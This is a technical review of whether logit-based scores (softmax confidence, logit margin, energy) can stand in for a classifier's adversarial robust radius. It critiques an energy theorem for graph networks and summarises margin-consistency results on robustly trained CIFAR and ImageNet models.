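# Logit-based confidence as a proxy for the local robust radius of a classifier

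## What the robust radius, confidence and energy measure

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Neural networks do this very accurately, but someone with access to a network can often change its prediction by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The size of the change needed varies from image to image, even within one network. The robust radius of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters its predicted class.

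Computing the radius takes far more computation than making a prediction. Since every prediction already produces a set of raw scores, researchers have asked whether a number computed from those scores could stand in for the radius. An input near the border between two classes should receive similar scores for both. This is close to exact for linear classifiers, but for deep networks it depends on how steeply the scores change as the input changes, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

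### Logits, confidence, margin and energy

A network with $K$ classes turns an input $x$ into $K$ real numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, called logits, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Every quantity in the table can be computed from one forward pass (a single run of the network on an input). The table gives their values for an example with three classes, A, B and C, whose logits are 4, 2 and 1.

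| Quantity | Formula | Value for logits (4, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | $e^{f_k} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$ | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 |
| Softmax confidence | largest softmax probability | 0.844 |
| Logit margin | largest logit minus second largest | 2 |
| Energy | $-\log \sum_j e^{f_j}$ | $-\log 64.7 = -4.17$ |

The margin depends only on the two largest logits, while the confidence depends on all of them. Adding a fourth class with a logit of 2 leaves the margin at 2 but lowers the confidence to 0.757. Energy depends mostly on the largest logit and is low when that logit is large. Its negative always lies between the largest logit and that logit plus $\log K$, which for the original three classes means between 4 and 5.10.

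The name "energy" comes from models in which low energy marks a probable input. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) used the logits of an ordinary classifier to define an unnormalised probability density over inputs, $\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$. They pointed out that adding the same number to every logit changes this density but not the classifier's behaviour. Logits of 14, 12 and 11 give the same confidence and margin as before, but an energy of −14.17. The radius also stays the same, which counts against the view that a theorem ties energy to the radius.

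### The robust radius and its norms

Write $\hat y(x)$ for the predicted class and $\delta$ for a perturbation, a change added to the input. The robust radius is

$$r_p(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\|_p : \hat y(x+\delta) \neq \hat y(x)\}.$$

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) shows that the robust radius equals the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, the surface on which the predicted class ties with another. Other names for it include minimum distortion and input margin. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) calls it the margin and distinguishes it from the logit margin, which is a gap between outputs rather than a distance between inputs.

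The definition compares the new prediction with the old one, not with the correct label, so a wrong prediction can have a large radius. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) instead compares the new prediction with the correct label and sets the radius of a misclassified input to zero.

The subscript $p$ names the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a perturbation. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line length, the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the usual reference sizes for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, these are 12 in $\ell_1$, 0.5 in $\ell_2$ and 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$.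 The $\ell_\infty$ size allows every colour value to change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. Radii in different norms are not interchangeable. A shift of 8/255 in all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ size.

### The linear case, where a formula exists

In a linear classifier each logit is a weighted sum of the input coordinates plus a constant, $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. The points where a rival class ties with the predicted one then form a flat surface, and the distance from a point to a flat surface has a closed formula. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use it to write the radius exactly:

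$$r_2(x) = \min_{k \neq \hat y} \frac{f_{\hat y}(x) - f_k(x)}{\|w_{\hat y} - w_k\|_2}.$$

For each rival class, the numerator is the predicted class's lead over that class, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which the lead can shrink as the input moves. The smallest ratio determines the radius.

The class with the nearest decision boundary need not be the one with the second-highest logit. Suppose the logits 4, 2 and 1 come from a linear classifier on two coordinates, with $f_A = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, $f_B = 3x_1 + 3x_2 - 1$ and $f_C = 1$, at the point (0, 1). The weights of A and B differ by (0, 1), a vector of length 1, so the boundary with B lies at distance 2/1 = 2. The weights of A and C differ by (3, 4), a vector of length 5, so the boundary with C lies at distance 3/5 = 0.6. The robust radius is therefore 0.6 and is set by C, the class with the lowest logit, while the logit margin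 of 2 is the gap between A and B.

For other norms, the formula is the same except that the denominator becomes the dual norm of the weight difference. For an $\ell_\infty$ radius, that is the $\ell_1$ norm, so the radius in the example becomes 3/7, or about 0.43.

With two classes there is only one rival and one weight difference, $\beta$, shared by all inputs, so the radius is the logit margin divided by the constant $\|\beta\|_2$. Giraudon and colleagues write this in terms of the cross-entropy loss $\ell$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For a correctly classified input, $r_2 = -\log(e^{\ell} - 1)/\|\beta\|_2$. Ordering the inputs of a two-class linear model by confidence therefore also orders them by radius. Even among linear models, this exact link holds only for two classes. Giraudon and colleagues also state bounds for more than two, but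 the proof assumes that the nearest rival is the runner-up, and the printed inequalities are the wrong way round. In the example above, the corrected bounds for rival C are 0.34 and 0.48, but the true radius is 0.6.

### The first-order version for a network

A deep network is not linear, but close to an input where it is smooth, a linear function approximates it well. Let $m(x)$ be the logit margin and $\nabla m(x)$ its gradient with respect to the input. For a small perturbation,

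$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \nabla m(x) \cdot \delta.$$

A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can lower the right-hand side by at most $\varepsilon \|\nabla m(x)\|_q$, where $q$ denotes the dual norm. The prediction changes when the margin reaches zero, which gives the estimate

$$r_p(x) \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_q}.$$

The estimated radius is the logit margin divided by its slope. If two inputs both have a margin of 2 but their slopes are 1 and 20, their estimated radii are 2 and 0.1. Xu and colleagues warn that a larger margin does not necessarily mean a larger radius, and differences in slope can explain why. If the slope hardly varied across inputs, the margin would rank them well by radius. The margin alone still would not give a distance, because doubling every logit doubles both the margin and the slope and leaves the radius unchanged.

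The ratio has two weaknesses as an estimate. First, it considers only the runner-up class, so in the linear example it gives 2 when the true radius is 0.6. The algorithm DeepFool avoids this by computing a separate ratio for each rival class and taking the smallest. Second, the linear approximation may be poor by the time the perturbation reaches the boundary. Xu and colleagues call the first-order estimate at the original input inaccurate. To address this, DeepFool moves to the boundary of the linear approximation, builds a new approximation there, and repeats until the predicted class changes. On one CIFAR-10 network this took 1.1 seconds per image on a 2015 laptop, compared with more than 50 seconds for an earlier method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

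### How researchers measure the radius

There is probably no efficient way to compute the exact robust radius for networks in general. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, with one piece for each pattern of active and inactive units, and the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier proofs that deciding whether a ReLU network is robust within a given distance is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general algorithm is known. It adds that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the $\ell_1$ radius within a factor of $0.99 \ln n$ for a network of $n$ neurons. At 10,000 neurons that factor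 is about nine. These worst-case results do not rule out good estimates for a particular network, but in practice researchers settle for an upper or lower bound.

Attacks give upper bounds on the robust radius. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the prediction, and the radius can be no larger than any such perturbation it finds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a failed search proves little, because the input may be robust or the attack may have missed a better perturbation. Scionis and colleagues measure an attack's computation in passes through the network, forward to compute the logits and backward to compute gradients. They allow a single attack up to 1,000 passes per image, and because different attacks succeed on different images, they combine several in ensembles that use 4,000 to 12,000. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark ensemble, uses up to 7,566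 and only tests whether an image withstands perturbations of one chosen size. Computing the logits takes one forward pass.

Nearly all the evidence on whether logits track the radius therefore compares them with the results of attacks, and an attack that does badly on certain inputs will overstate their radii. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. They estimated $\ell_\infty$ radii for 10,000 test images per dataset with FAB, an attack that looks for the closest boundary point, and counted the correctly classified images with an estimate above 8/255. About the same share should still be classified correctly after AutoAttack is run at 8/255. On average the two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This is good agreement at one distance, but it does not test the accuracy of each estimate.

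A verifier tries to prove that no perturbation up to a given size changes the prediction. A successful proof gives a lower bound on the robust radius, called a certificate. Fast verifiers save time by computing looser bounds. One of the methods of Weng and colleagues encloses each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative between two parallel lines and carries the resulting bounds through the layers. If the predicted class still has the highest score in the worst case, that perturbation size is certified. On small networks, where an exact solver could finish, their certificates were within a factor of two to three of the true radius and took less than a ten-thousandth of the solver's time to compute.

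Given enough time, a complete verifier can determine whether any perturbation up to a given size changes the classifier's prediction, and a binary search over sizes then narrows down the radius. Bosman, Berger and colleagues did this for 12 small handwritten-digit classifiers in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. Ordinary binary search needed about 13 queries and 10,162 seconds (nearly three hours) of processor time per image to place the radius within an interval 0.002 wide.

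Faster tools have not removed the problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set drawn from six seven-layer networks trained to be certifiable. The winning tool left 2,994 of 60,000 queries on these networks unresolved after 1,000 seconds each, including 14.33% of the queries on the hardest network. Each query tested a single perturbation size, so finding a radius would take several queries.

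### Three jobs for a proxy

The claim that a number is a proxy for the robust radius can mean different things, and evidence for one meaning often doesn't support another.

The weakest claim is that inputs with a lower score tend to have a smaller radius. This agreement in ordering is usually measured with Kendall's tau, the share of input pairs that the two quantities order alike minus the share they order oppositely. A tau of 1 means the orderings are identical, and a tau of 0.8 means that, barring ties, nine pairs in ten agree. Ranking inputs by score requires no units and no knowledge of any actual radius. An engineer who has thousands of inputs but can verify only a few hundred would like to start with the most fragile, and Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using the logit margin to choose these inputs for verification and heavier attacks.

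Flagging means identifying inputs whose radius falls below a chosen value, such as 8/255. The threshold is set by running attacks on a sample of inputs and finding the logit margin that best separates fragile inputs from robust ones. Any new input with a margin below the threshold is then flagged. The threshold applies only to the model used to set it, since another model's logits may be on a different scale. Flagging can work even when the margin orders inputs by radius imperfectly, provided that the mistakes lie far from the threshold. Its errors are missing fragile inputs and flagging robust ones. A deployed system cannot run thousands of passes on every image, but it can quickly compare one number with a threshold and send doubtful cases to a person.

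Certifying an input means proving that no perturbation smaller than a given distance changes the prediction. No correlation between confidence and robust radius, however strong, can prove this, because an adversary needs only one exception. Ngnawé and colleagues state that their method provides no certificates. Turning a logit margin into a certificate requires a bound on how fast the margin can fall as the input changes. Such proofs matter most in aviation or medicine, where a regulator may want a guarantee that does not depend on which attacks the developers tried. Certificates do not necessarily rank inputs correctly by robust radius, though. A loose method might certify 0.1 for an input whose true radius is 1 and 0.2 for one whose true radius is 0.3. Both certificates would be correct, but they would put the two inputs in the wrong order.

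## The view that energy rises as the robust radius shrinks

The most direct claim that energy can stand in for the robust radius comes from research on graphs, which are nodes joined by edges, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. In *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Qiu, Zou and Wang (2026) state as a theorem that energy falls as the radius grows. They base a training method on this claim, and classifiers trained with it do better on unfamiliar graphs.

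### Small shifts that flip predictions

A graph neural network turns a graph into a vector, called its representation or embedding, and a small classifier then turns the vector into logits. Accuracy usually drops under distribution shift, when the test graphs differ systematically from the training graphs. Qiu and colleagues point to errors in which the network puts a test graph in a different class from training graphs with nearly the same representation. These errors are surprising because one would expect the network to fail mainly on the test graphs that least resemble the training data.

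Qiu and colleagues say that an input $x$ exhibits a minimal shift flip if some perturbation of size at most $\epsilon_x$ changes its prediction while moving its representation by at most $\epsilon_h$. Any such input has a robust radius of at most $\epsilon_x$, so explaining these flips means explaining why some radii are so small. They describe the flips as frequent but don't report how many of a model's errors are of this kind.

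A graph's edges are either present or absent, so a graph can't change by an arbitrarily small amount as a photograph can. The formal definition of the radius refers to a generic input $x$, but Qiu and colleagues describe the radius as a distance in representation space, so it differs from the pixel distances that image researchers measure.

### From sharp minima to high energy

Their explanation starts with the parameters of the trained network. Training stops at a setting where the loss is low, but the loss may rise quickly around that setting (a sharp minimum) or slowly (a flat one). Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, is a training method that looks for flat minima. Instead of the loss at the current parameters $w$, it minimises the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of them:

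$$\max_{\|\delta_w\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}(w + \delta_w).$$

Models trained this way often generalise better. Qiu and colleagues argue that the robust radius is the counterpart of $\rho$ for inputs, so a sharp minimum goes with a small radius. However, their derivation equates upper bounds on the two loss increases rather than the increases themselves.

Qiu and colleagues next use the first-order estimate of the radius, the margin divided by the slope, to connect a small radius with a small margin. They then connect a small margin with low confidence, and low confidence with high energy. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) had already derived the first-order estimate for neural networks.

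Independent evidence supports part of the last link. Energy is a common score for detecting inputs unlike the training data, because a network tends to give such inputs small logits for every class. Qiu and colleagues found that energy in two synthetic graph datasets was lowest for training graphs and higher for graphs with unfamiliar structure. In the dataset where graph size changes, energy rose steadily from the training set to the larger validation and test graphs.

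A classifier might plausibly give a familiar graph, well inside the region of its class, one large logit and a wide margin. It might give an unfamiliar graph small logits, with the top two nearly equal, so that a slight change would flip its class. If most inputs fell along the range between these cases, energy would rise as inputs became less familiar and their predictions more fragile.

### Theorem 3.8 and its assumptions

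Theorem 3.8 is the general claim that a classifier's energy $E(x)$ decreases monotonically as the robust radius $r(x)$ increases. Taken literally, this would mean that of any two inputs, the one with the higher energy has the smaller radius.

The proof relies on several assumptions, which Qiu and colleagues set out separately from the theorem:

- The margin is differentiable near $x$, its gradient is not zero, and the decision boundary is locally smooth. The proof can then replace the radius with margin over slope.
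- The logits are differentiable near $x$, and a single class has the largest logit throughout that neighbourhood.
- The largest logit, $L$, stays fixed while the margin varies.

The last assumption is the most restrictive because, with $L$ fixed, two inputs can differ in energy only through their lower logits. Qiu and colleagues justify it by saying that one can subtract $L$ from every logit before comparing inputs, and that this changes the energy by a constant. They state the theorem without any of these conditions, and in the remark that follows they apply it to shifted samples in general. The printed proof also contains a sign error, so the claim needs support from the experiments.

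### A training method built on energy

If the theorem were true, it would be very useful for training. Enlarging the radius directly would require a search for the nearest boundary point at every update. Using margin over slope takes less computation, but the slope is a gradient, so optimising the ratio requires second derivatives. Optimising energy requires only an ordinary backward pass.

The method, Energy-Guided Dual-stage Augmentation (E2A), first trains the graph network in the ordinary way. Alongside it, E2A trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses each representation into a short code $z$ and reconstructs it from $z$ and the class label. From a random code and a label, the trained autoencoder can produce a new representation resembling those of real training graphs in that class.

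In the last part of training, E2A makes these generated representations harder to classify. It changes the code in small steps that raise the energy:

$$z^{(t+1)} = z^{(t)} + \eta\, \nabla_z E\big(h(\mathrm{Dec}(z^{(t)}))\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{Dec}$ is the decoder that turns a code into a representation, $h$ is the classifier and $\eta$ is the step size. After $T$ steps, the decoded result should resemble the representation of an unfamiliar graph. Qiu and colleagues move the code rather than the representation so that the decoder keeps the result plausible for its class.

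The final step pulls the energy back down by changing the network. With $e_{\mathrm{id}}$ for the energy of a real training representation and $e_{\mathrm{ood}}$ for that of a perturbed one, the loss is

$$(e_{\mathrm{ood}} - e_{\mathrm{id}})^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{cross-entropy on the perturbed representation}.$$

The first term reduces the difference between the two energies. The second trains the classifier to assign the original label to the perturbed representation. This resembles adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs perturbed to raise its loss, except that E2A chooses the perturbation based on energy.

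A network could satisfy the first term without changing any radius, by adding the same positive number to all the logits of an unfamiliar representation, which would lower its energy. The cross-entropy term affects the boundary more directly, because it decreases as the correct class's logit rises relative to the others on the perturbed representation.

### Results on shifted graphs

Qiu and colleagues tested E2A on 13 splits of seven datasets. In each split, the test graphs differ from the training graphs in a chosen way. Several splits come from *GOOD* (2022), a benchmark for graph classifiers under distribution shift. Each graph in its synthetic Motif dataset consists of a base graph, such as a wheel or a ladder, joined to one of three small shapes, and only the small shape determines the class. Motif-basis tests on base graphs absent from training, while Motif-size tests on graphs larger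 than those in training. In HIV-scaffold, the classifier predicts whether a molecule inhibits HIV replication, and the test molecules have different structural cores from the training molecules.

E2A beat ordinary training on all 13 splits. Accuracy on the shifted test graphs rose from 53.46% to 77.96% on Motif-size and from 63.80% to 77.43% on Motif-basis. Accuracy on unshifted graphs barely changed, going from 90.73% to 91.23% on Motif-size and from 92.60% to 92.17% on Motif-basis. On HIV-scaffold, ROC-AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, rose from 69.55% to 73.31%. The gains were smaller on some molecular data, and the smallest was about one point.

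One perturbation step per update added about 15% to training time on Motif-size, and ten steps added about 70%. Prediction took about as long as before.

E2A outscored all 12 other methods, including ordinary training, on 12 of the 13 splits. The exception was IC50-assay, a drug-binding task, where EQuAD scored 73.26 to E2A's 72.93. Some of these wins are too narrow to mean much. On SST2, a sentiment dataset, E2A led by 0.08 points with a standard deviation of 1.02 over three runs.

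The count also depends on which scores are used for LECI, a rival method. *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports higher LECI scores on three splits than Qiu and colleagues do.

| Split | Ordinary training | E2A | LECI, as listed by Qiu and colleagues | LECI, in its own paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
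| Motif-size | 53.46 | 77.96 | 71.43 | 71.43 |
| Motif-basis | 63.80 | 77.43 | 73.16 | 84.56 |
| HIV-scaffold | 69.55 | 73.31 | 71.36 | 74.43 |
| Twitter | 57.04 | 59.33 | 57.63 | 59.64 |

With LECI's own figures, E2A is best on nine of the 13 splits. LECI has an advantage because it uses labels for the group each training graph comes from, which E2A doesn't need. But the comparison also omits a method that needs no such labels, from *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers and others. That method scores higher than E2A on six splits, including Motif-basis, where it scores 82.53. With both LECI's figures and this method included, E2A is best on five.

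Comparisons across papers are rough because even the baseline results differ. *GOOD* reports 68.66% for ordinary training on Motif-basis, about five points above the figure Qiu and colleagues use. On Motif-size, E2A's gain is large enough that it stays ahead of either paper's baseline.

These accuracy results don't test the theorem. Training on harder, correctly labelled examples may raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the radius, and other methods make large gains on Motif without any argument about energy. *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) trains a network to discard edges that are irrelevant to the class. The method reaches 91.48% on Motif-basis, well above E2A, but only 66.53% on Motif-size. The test graphs in these splits also differ from the training graphs by design, so a higher score doesn't show that E2A fixed the near-identical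 cases that motivated it.

An ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time, could have isolated the effect of energy. Qiu and colleagues report that both terms of the loss are essential. On shifted Motif-size graphs, accuracy was 49.64% with only the energy term and 41.63% with only the cross-entropy term, both below the 53.46% of ordinary training. If lowering energy enlarged the radius, and a larger radius protected against shift, the energy term alone should have improved accuracy at least a little.

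These numbers are too doubtful to use as evidence either way. Three of the ablation's Motif-size figures (75.41, 76.12 and 49.64) also appear in the ablation of *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, where they are reported for a different method and different datasets. A variant that perturbs representations directly also has the same scores on unshifted Motif-size and HIV-scaffold graphs as ordinary training has on shifted ones. Copying errors seem the most likely explanation. The code is public, so someone could rerun the ablation.

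### What the radius curves show

Two plots show the radius itself during training. In the first, under ordinary training, the radius steadily shrinks while training accuracy keeps rising and test accuracy peaks and then declines. In the second, on Motif-size, the radius grows once E2A's perturbation training begins, and accuracy on shifted graphs improves. This is the best evidence in the paper for its general account, because the radii grew after a procedure designed to lower the energy of fragile representations. But the procedure also trains the classifier on perturbed examples with correct labels, which could enlarge the radii even if energy played no role.

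The radii in these plots are first-order estimates, calculated by dividing the margin by the slope, and can be too large or too small. Qiu and colleagues did not check them by running an attack, which would have given an upper bound on each radius.

How much this matters depends on how close to linear the logits are between an input and the boundary. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) tracked the logits of a training example as an adversarial perturbation grew, and a linear approximation predicted well where the top two would cross. But *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) notes that an adversarial example may lie nearby even where the loss has a small gradient and would have to rise a lot before the input was misclassified. Training could change the approximation's error as well as the radius, so a trend in the estimated radius does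 not necessarily reflect a change in the true one.

Radii in representation space are also hard to compare across epochs, because training changes that space. Suppose the encoder doubles the length of every representation and the classifier halves the weights it applies to them. Every graph keeps the same logits, but every distance to the boundary doubles. Part of a rise or fall in the curves could come from such rescaling.

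The first plot may even conflict with the idea that energy rises as the radius shrinks. Ordinary training encourages wider margins on the training examples. If margins widened while the estimated radius shrank, the slope must have grown faster than the margin, and energy may well have fallen. A plot of energy over the same epochs would show whether it did, but Qiu and colleagues don't provide one. In any case, the theorem concerns different inputs to one fixed classifier, so it doesn't directly apply to a curve over epochs, during which the classifier changes.

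One could test the theorem by computing energy and radius for each graph on one trained network and checking whether the two orderings agree. Qiu and colleagues don't make this comparison; they show the radius only as a curve over training and energy only as a distribution over groups of graphs. The groups with unfamiliar graphs have higher energy, but within a group the graphs with the highest energy could still have the largest radii. With their own estimate of the radius, the check would take one forward and one backward pass per graph, followed by a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau. Running attacks on a few hundred of the graphs would then show whether the estimate ranks them correctly.

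## The view that the logit margin ranks radii in robustly trained models

Ngnawé and colleagues compared logit margins with estimated radii input by input, a check that Qiu and colleagues did not run for energy. On 30 of the 32 classifiers of small photographs they tested, margins and estimated radii gave largely the same ordering of inputs.

This view covers only models trained to withstand adversarial examples. In a model without such training, an attack of the usual size can flip nearly every prediction, so proponents of the view see little point in asking which images are the most fragile.

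### Margin consistency and its theorem

Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if ordering inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ordering them by robust radius. With $r(x)$ for the radius and $m(x)$ for the margin, the condition is

$$r(x_1) \le r(x_2) \iff m(x_1) \le m(x_2) \quad \text{for all } x_1, x_2.$$

The condition concerns only the order of the radii. If one input has twice the margin of another, its radius must be larger, but it could be 1% larger or ten times as large.

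For a given distance $\varepsilon$, an input is fragile if its radius is at most $\varepsilon$, and robust otherwise. A threshold $\lambda$ flags the fragile inputs in a set perfectly if they are exactly the inputs with a margin of at most $\lambda$. According to their theorem, a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every $\varepsilon$ and every finite set of inputs, some threshold does this.

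To prove that consistency is enough, let $\lambda$ be the margin of the fragile input with the largest radius. Every other fragile input has a radius no larger, so by consistency its margin is at most $\lambda$. Every robust input has a larger radius, so its margin is above $\lambda$.

Conversely, suppose the margin and the radius rank two images differently. Image A has a radius of 0.05 and a margin of 1, while image B has a radius of 0.02 and a margin of 3. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$, A is robust and B is fragile, but any margin threshold high enough to flag B as fragile also flags A. A single disagreement therefore means that, at some distance, no threshold perfectly separates robust images from fragile ones.

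The printed proof omits pairs with equal radii but different margins. This case is easy to add if the network is continuous. Moving the input with the larger margin slightly towards its nearest boundary point makes its radius the smaller of the two, but barely changes its margin, which is still the larger. Margin and radius then order the pair differently, as they do for A and B.

The proof does not depend on logits or neural networks. The same equivalence would hold for energy, softmax confidence or any other score, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a trained network to be margin-consistent. It is useful because it reduces a question about thresholds to a question about order, which Kendall's tau can measure. However, it covers only perfect agreement. When tau is 0.8, for example, the quality of a threshold depends on where the disagreements fall.

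### The margin as a distance between features

The last layer of the network provides one reason to expect some agreement. The earlier layers map an image $x$ to a feature vector $h(x)$, and the last layer is a linear classifier on those features, with logits $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$. The exact formula for linear classifiers therefore applies in feature space, so the distance from $h(x)$ to the boundary with a rival class is the difference between the predicted class's logit and the rival's, divided by the distance between their weight vectors.

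In the earlier three-class example, the runner-up was not the nearest rival, because the weights of A and C lay five times as far apart as those of A and B. If every pair of weight vectors is the same distance $c$ apart, the runner-up is always the nearest rival, and the distance to the boundary in feature space is $m(x)/c$.

The weight vectors in real networks are only roughly equally spaced. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with the exact feature-space distance in place of the margin. Tau changed by at most 0.04 on the CIFAR-10 models they list and at most 0.01 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They recommend the margin because it avoids computing a ratio for every rival. But the weight distances don't change after training, so an engineer could store them and compute the exact distance with little extra work. On one CIFAR-10 model, with the threshold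 set to catch 95% of the fragile images, using the exact distance would have cut the share of robust images flagged by mistake from 31% to 26%.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Most of the 32 models came from RobustBench, a public collection of robustly trained classifiers, and Ngnawé and colleagues trained five more themselves. The models include convolutional networks and transformers, and their robust accuracy (the share of test images they still classify correctly under attack) ranges from 19% to 68%.

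The radii are the FAB estimates that Ngnawé and colleagues had checked against AutoAttack. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB, which works much like DeepFool but with a bias that keeps the result close to the original image. Ngnawé and colleagues set no limit on perturbation size, so that the attack could look for a boundary point for every image. Xu and colleagues found that FAB reliably reaches a locally closest boundary point if it runs long enough, though another part of the boundary may still be nearer.

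The table leaves out the two exceptions. It includes smaller tests on Euclidean ($\ell_2$) radii and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Ngnawé and colleagues used 1,000 images for the ImageNet tests. AUROC is the percentage chance that a random fragile image has a smaller margin than a random robust one. The last column gives the share of robust images flagged by mistake when the threshold catches 95% of the fragile ones.

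| Data and number of models | Distance $\varepsilon$ | Kendall's tau | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 models | 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93.0 to 97.9 | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 models | 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94.4 to 98.0 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 models | 0.5 in $\ell_2$ | 0.66 to 0.80 | 95.6 to 99.0 | 6% to 22% |
| ImageNet, 5 models | 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ | 0.63 to 0.78 | 91.0 to 96.3 | 25% to 36% |

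A tau of 0.68 means that margin and radius put 84% of image pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.85 means about 92%. This is a strong result for a single number from one forward pass, but the errors would still matter in use. In a set of 500 fragile and 500 robust images, a threshold that catches 475 of the fragile images would miss the other 25 and, going by the CIFAR rows for $\ell_\infty$, would also flag between 62 and 164 robust ones.

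Tau and detection quality are only loosely correlated. One CIFAR-10 model with a tau of 0.73 has an AUROC of 96.9, while a CIFAR-100 model with a tau of 0.83 has an AUROC of 96.6. AUROC compares only pairs with one image on each side of $\varepsilon$, so mistakes in ordering two fragile images or two robust ones don't affect it.

The results do not seem to depend on the choice of 8/255. Ngnawé and colleagues varied the distance from 2/255 to 32/255 on two of the better models, and AUROC stayed between 97 and 99. But at the extremes, almost all the images fall on one side of the threshold, so those figures are less informative.

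A more robust model isn't necessarily more margin-consistent. The CIFAR-100 model with a robust accuracy of 19% has a tau of 0.83, higher than that of any CIFAR-10 model, including one with a robust accuracy of 68%. So a developer can't assume that the margin will rank images well because a model has a good benchmark score.

### The two exceptions

The logit margin ranks images poorly on two CIFAR-10 models, with a tau of 0.28 on one and 0.43 on the other. On both, the threshold that catches 95% of fragile images also flags 83% of robust ones. This is close to useless for a detector, since flagging 95% of all images at random would catch as many fragile images and flag about 95% of robust ones.

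Both models come from methods designed to enlarge the radius directly. The model with the lower tau comes from *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018). Ordinary adversarial training uses the same perturbation limit for every image, but MMA training adapts the limit to each image's distance from the boundary. It trains on the loss at the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction.

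The other model comes from Xu and colleagues, who had noticed a problem with ordinary adversarial training. In a single update, the boundary moved closer to about 29% of the correctly classified images whose radius was already below 8/255. Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), gives each image a cost that falls as its radius $R$ grows:

$$\text{cost}(R) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha} e^{-\alpha R} \quad \text{for } R < r_0, \qquad 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

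The cost falls fastest at small radii, so training favours the most fragile images. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, $r_0$ was 16/255.

The DyART model in this test has the highest ordinary accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 models (93.7%) and the third-highest robust accuracy (63.9%). Its radii are large, but the margin ranks them poorly.

Ngnawé and colleagues don't explain the exceptions. One possible reason is that DyART does little to constrain the size of the logits at the original image. Its total loss adds the penalty on small radii described above to the cross-entropy on unperturbed images. The cross-entropy rewards a wide margin and the penalty rewards a large radius, but the loss doesn't directly tie the two together. Ordinary adversarial training ties them more closely because it rewards a margin that remains wide after a perturbation of fixed size.

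This can't be the full explanation, since a Euclidean version of the model from Ding and colleagues reaches a tau of 0.66, which is the lowest of the ten Euclidean models, but the next lowest is 0.69. Xu and colleagues point out that the gradient formula behind MMA training does not cover the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which might account for the difference between the two versions. But their own formula does cover that norm, and their model is still an exception.

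For these two models, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the radius from the features. They used 5,000 training images with radii estimated by attack and held out 1,000 for validation. The network has five fully connected layers of 512 units, and they fitted it by minimising squared error. They call its output a pseudo-margin.

| Model | Score | Kendall's tau | AUROC | False alarms |
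|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5 | 83% |
| Ding and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88.5 | 51% |
| Xu and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3 | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 93.7 | 33% |

The features of both models therefore contain information about the radius that the logit margin does not capture. On these two models, the pseudo-margin still ranks images less well than the plain margin does on any other CIFAR model, and it requires attacking thousands of images first. Ngnawé and colleagues report it only for these two exceptions, so it could also improve on the margin in models where the margin already works.

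### Why the orderings might agree

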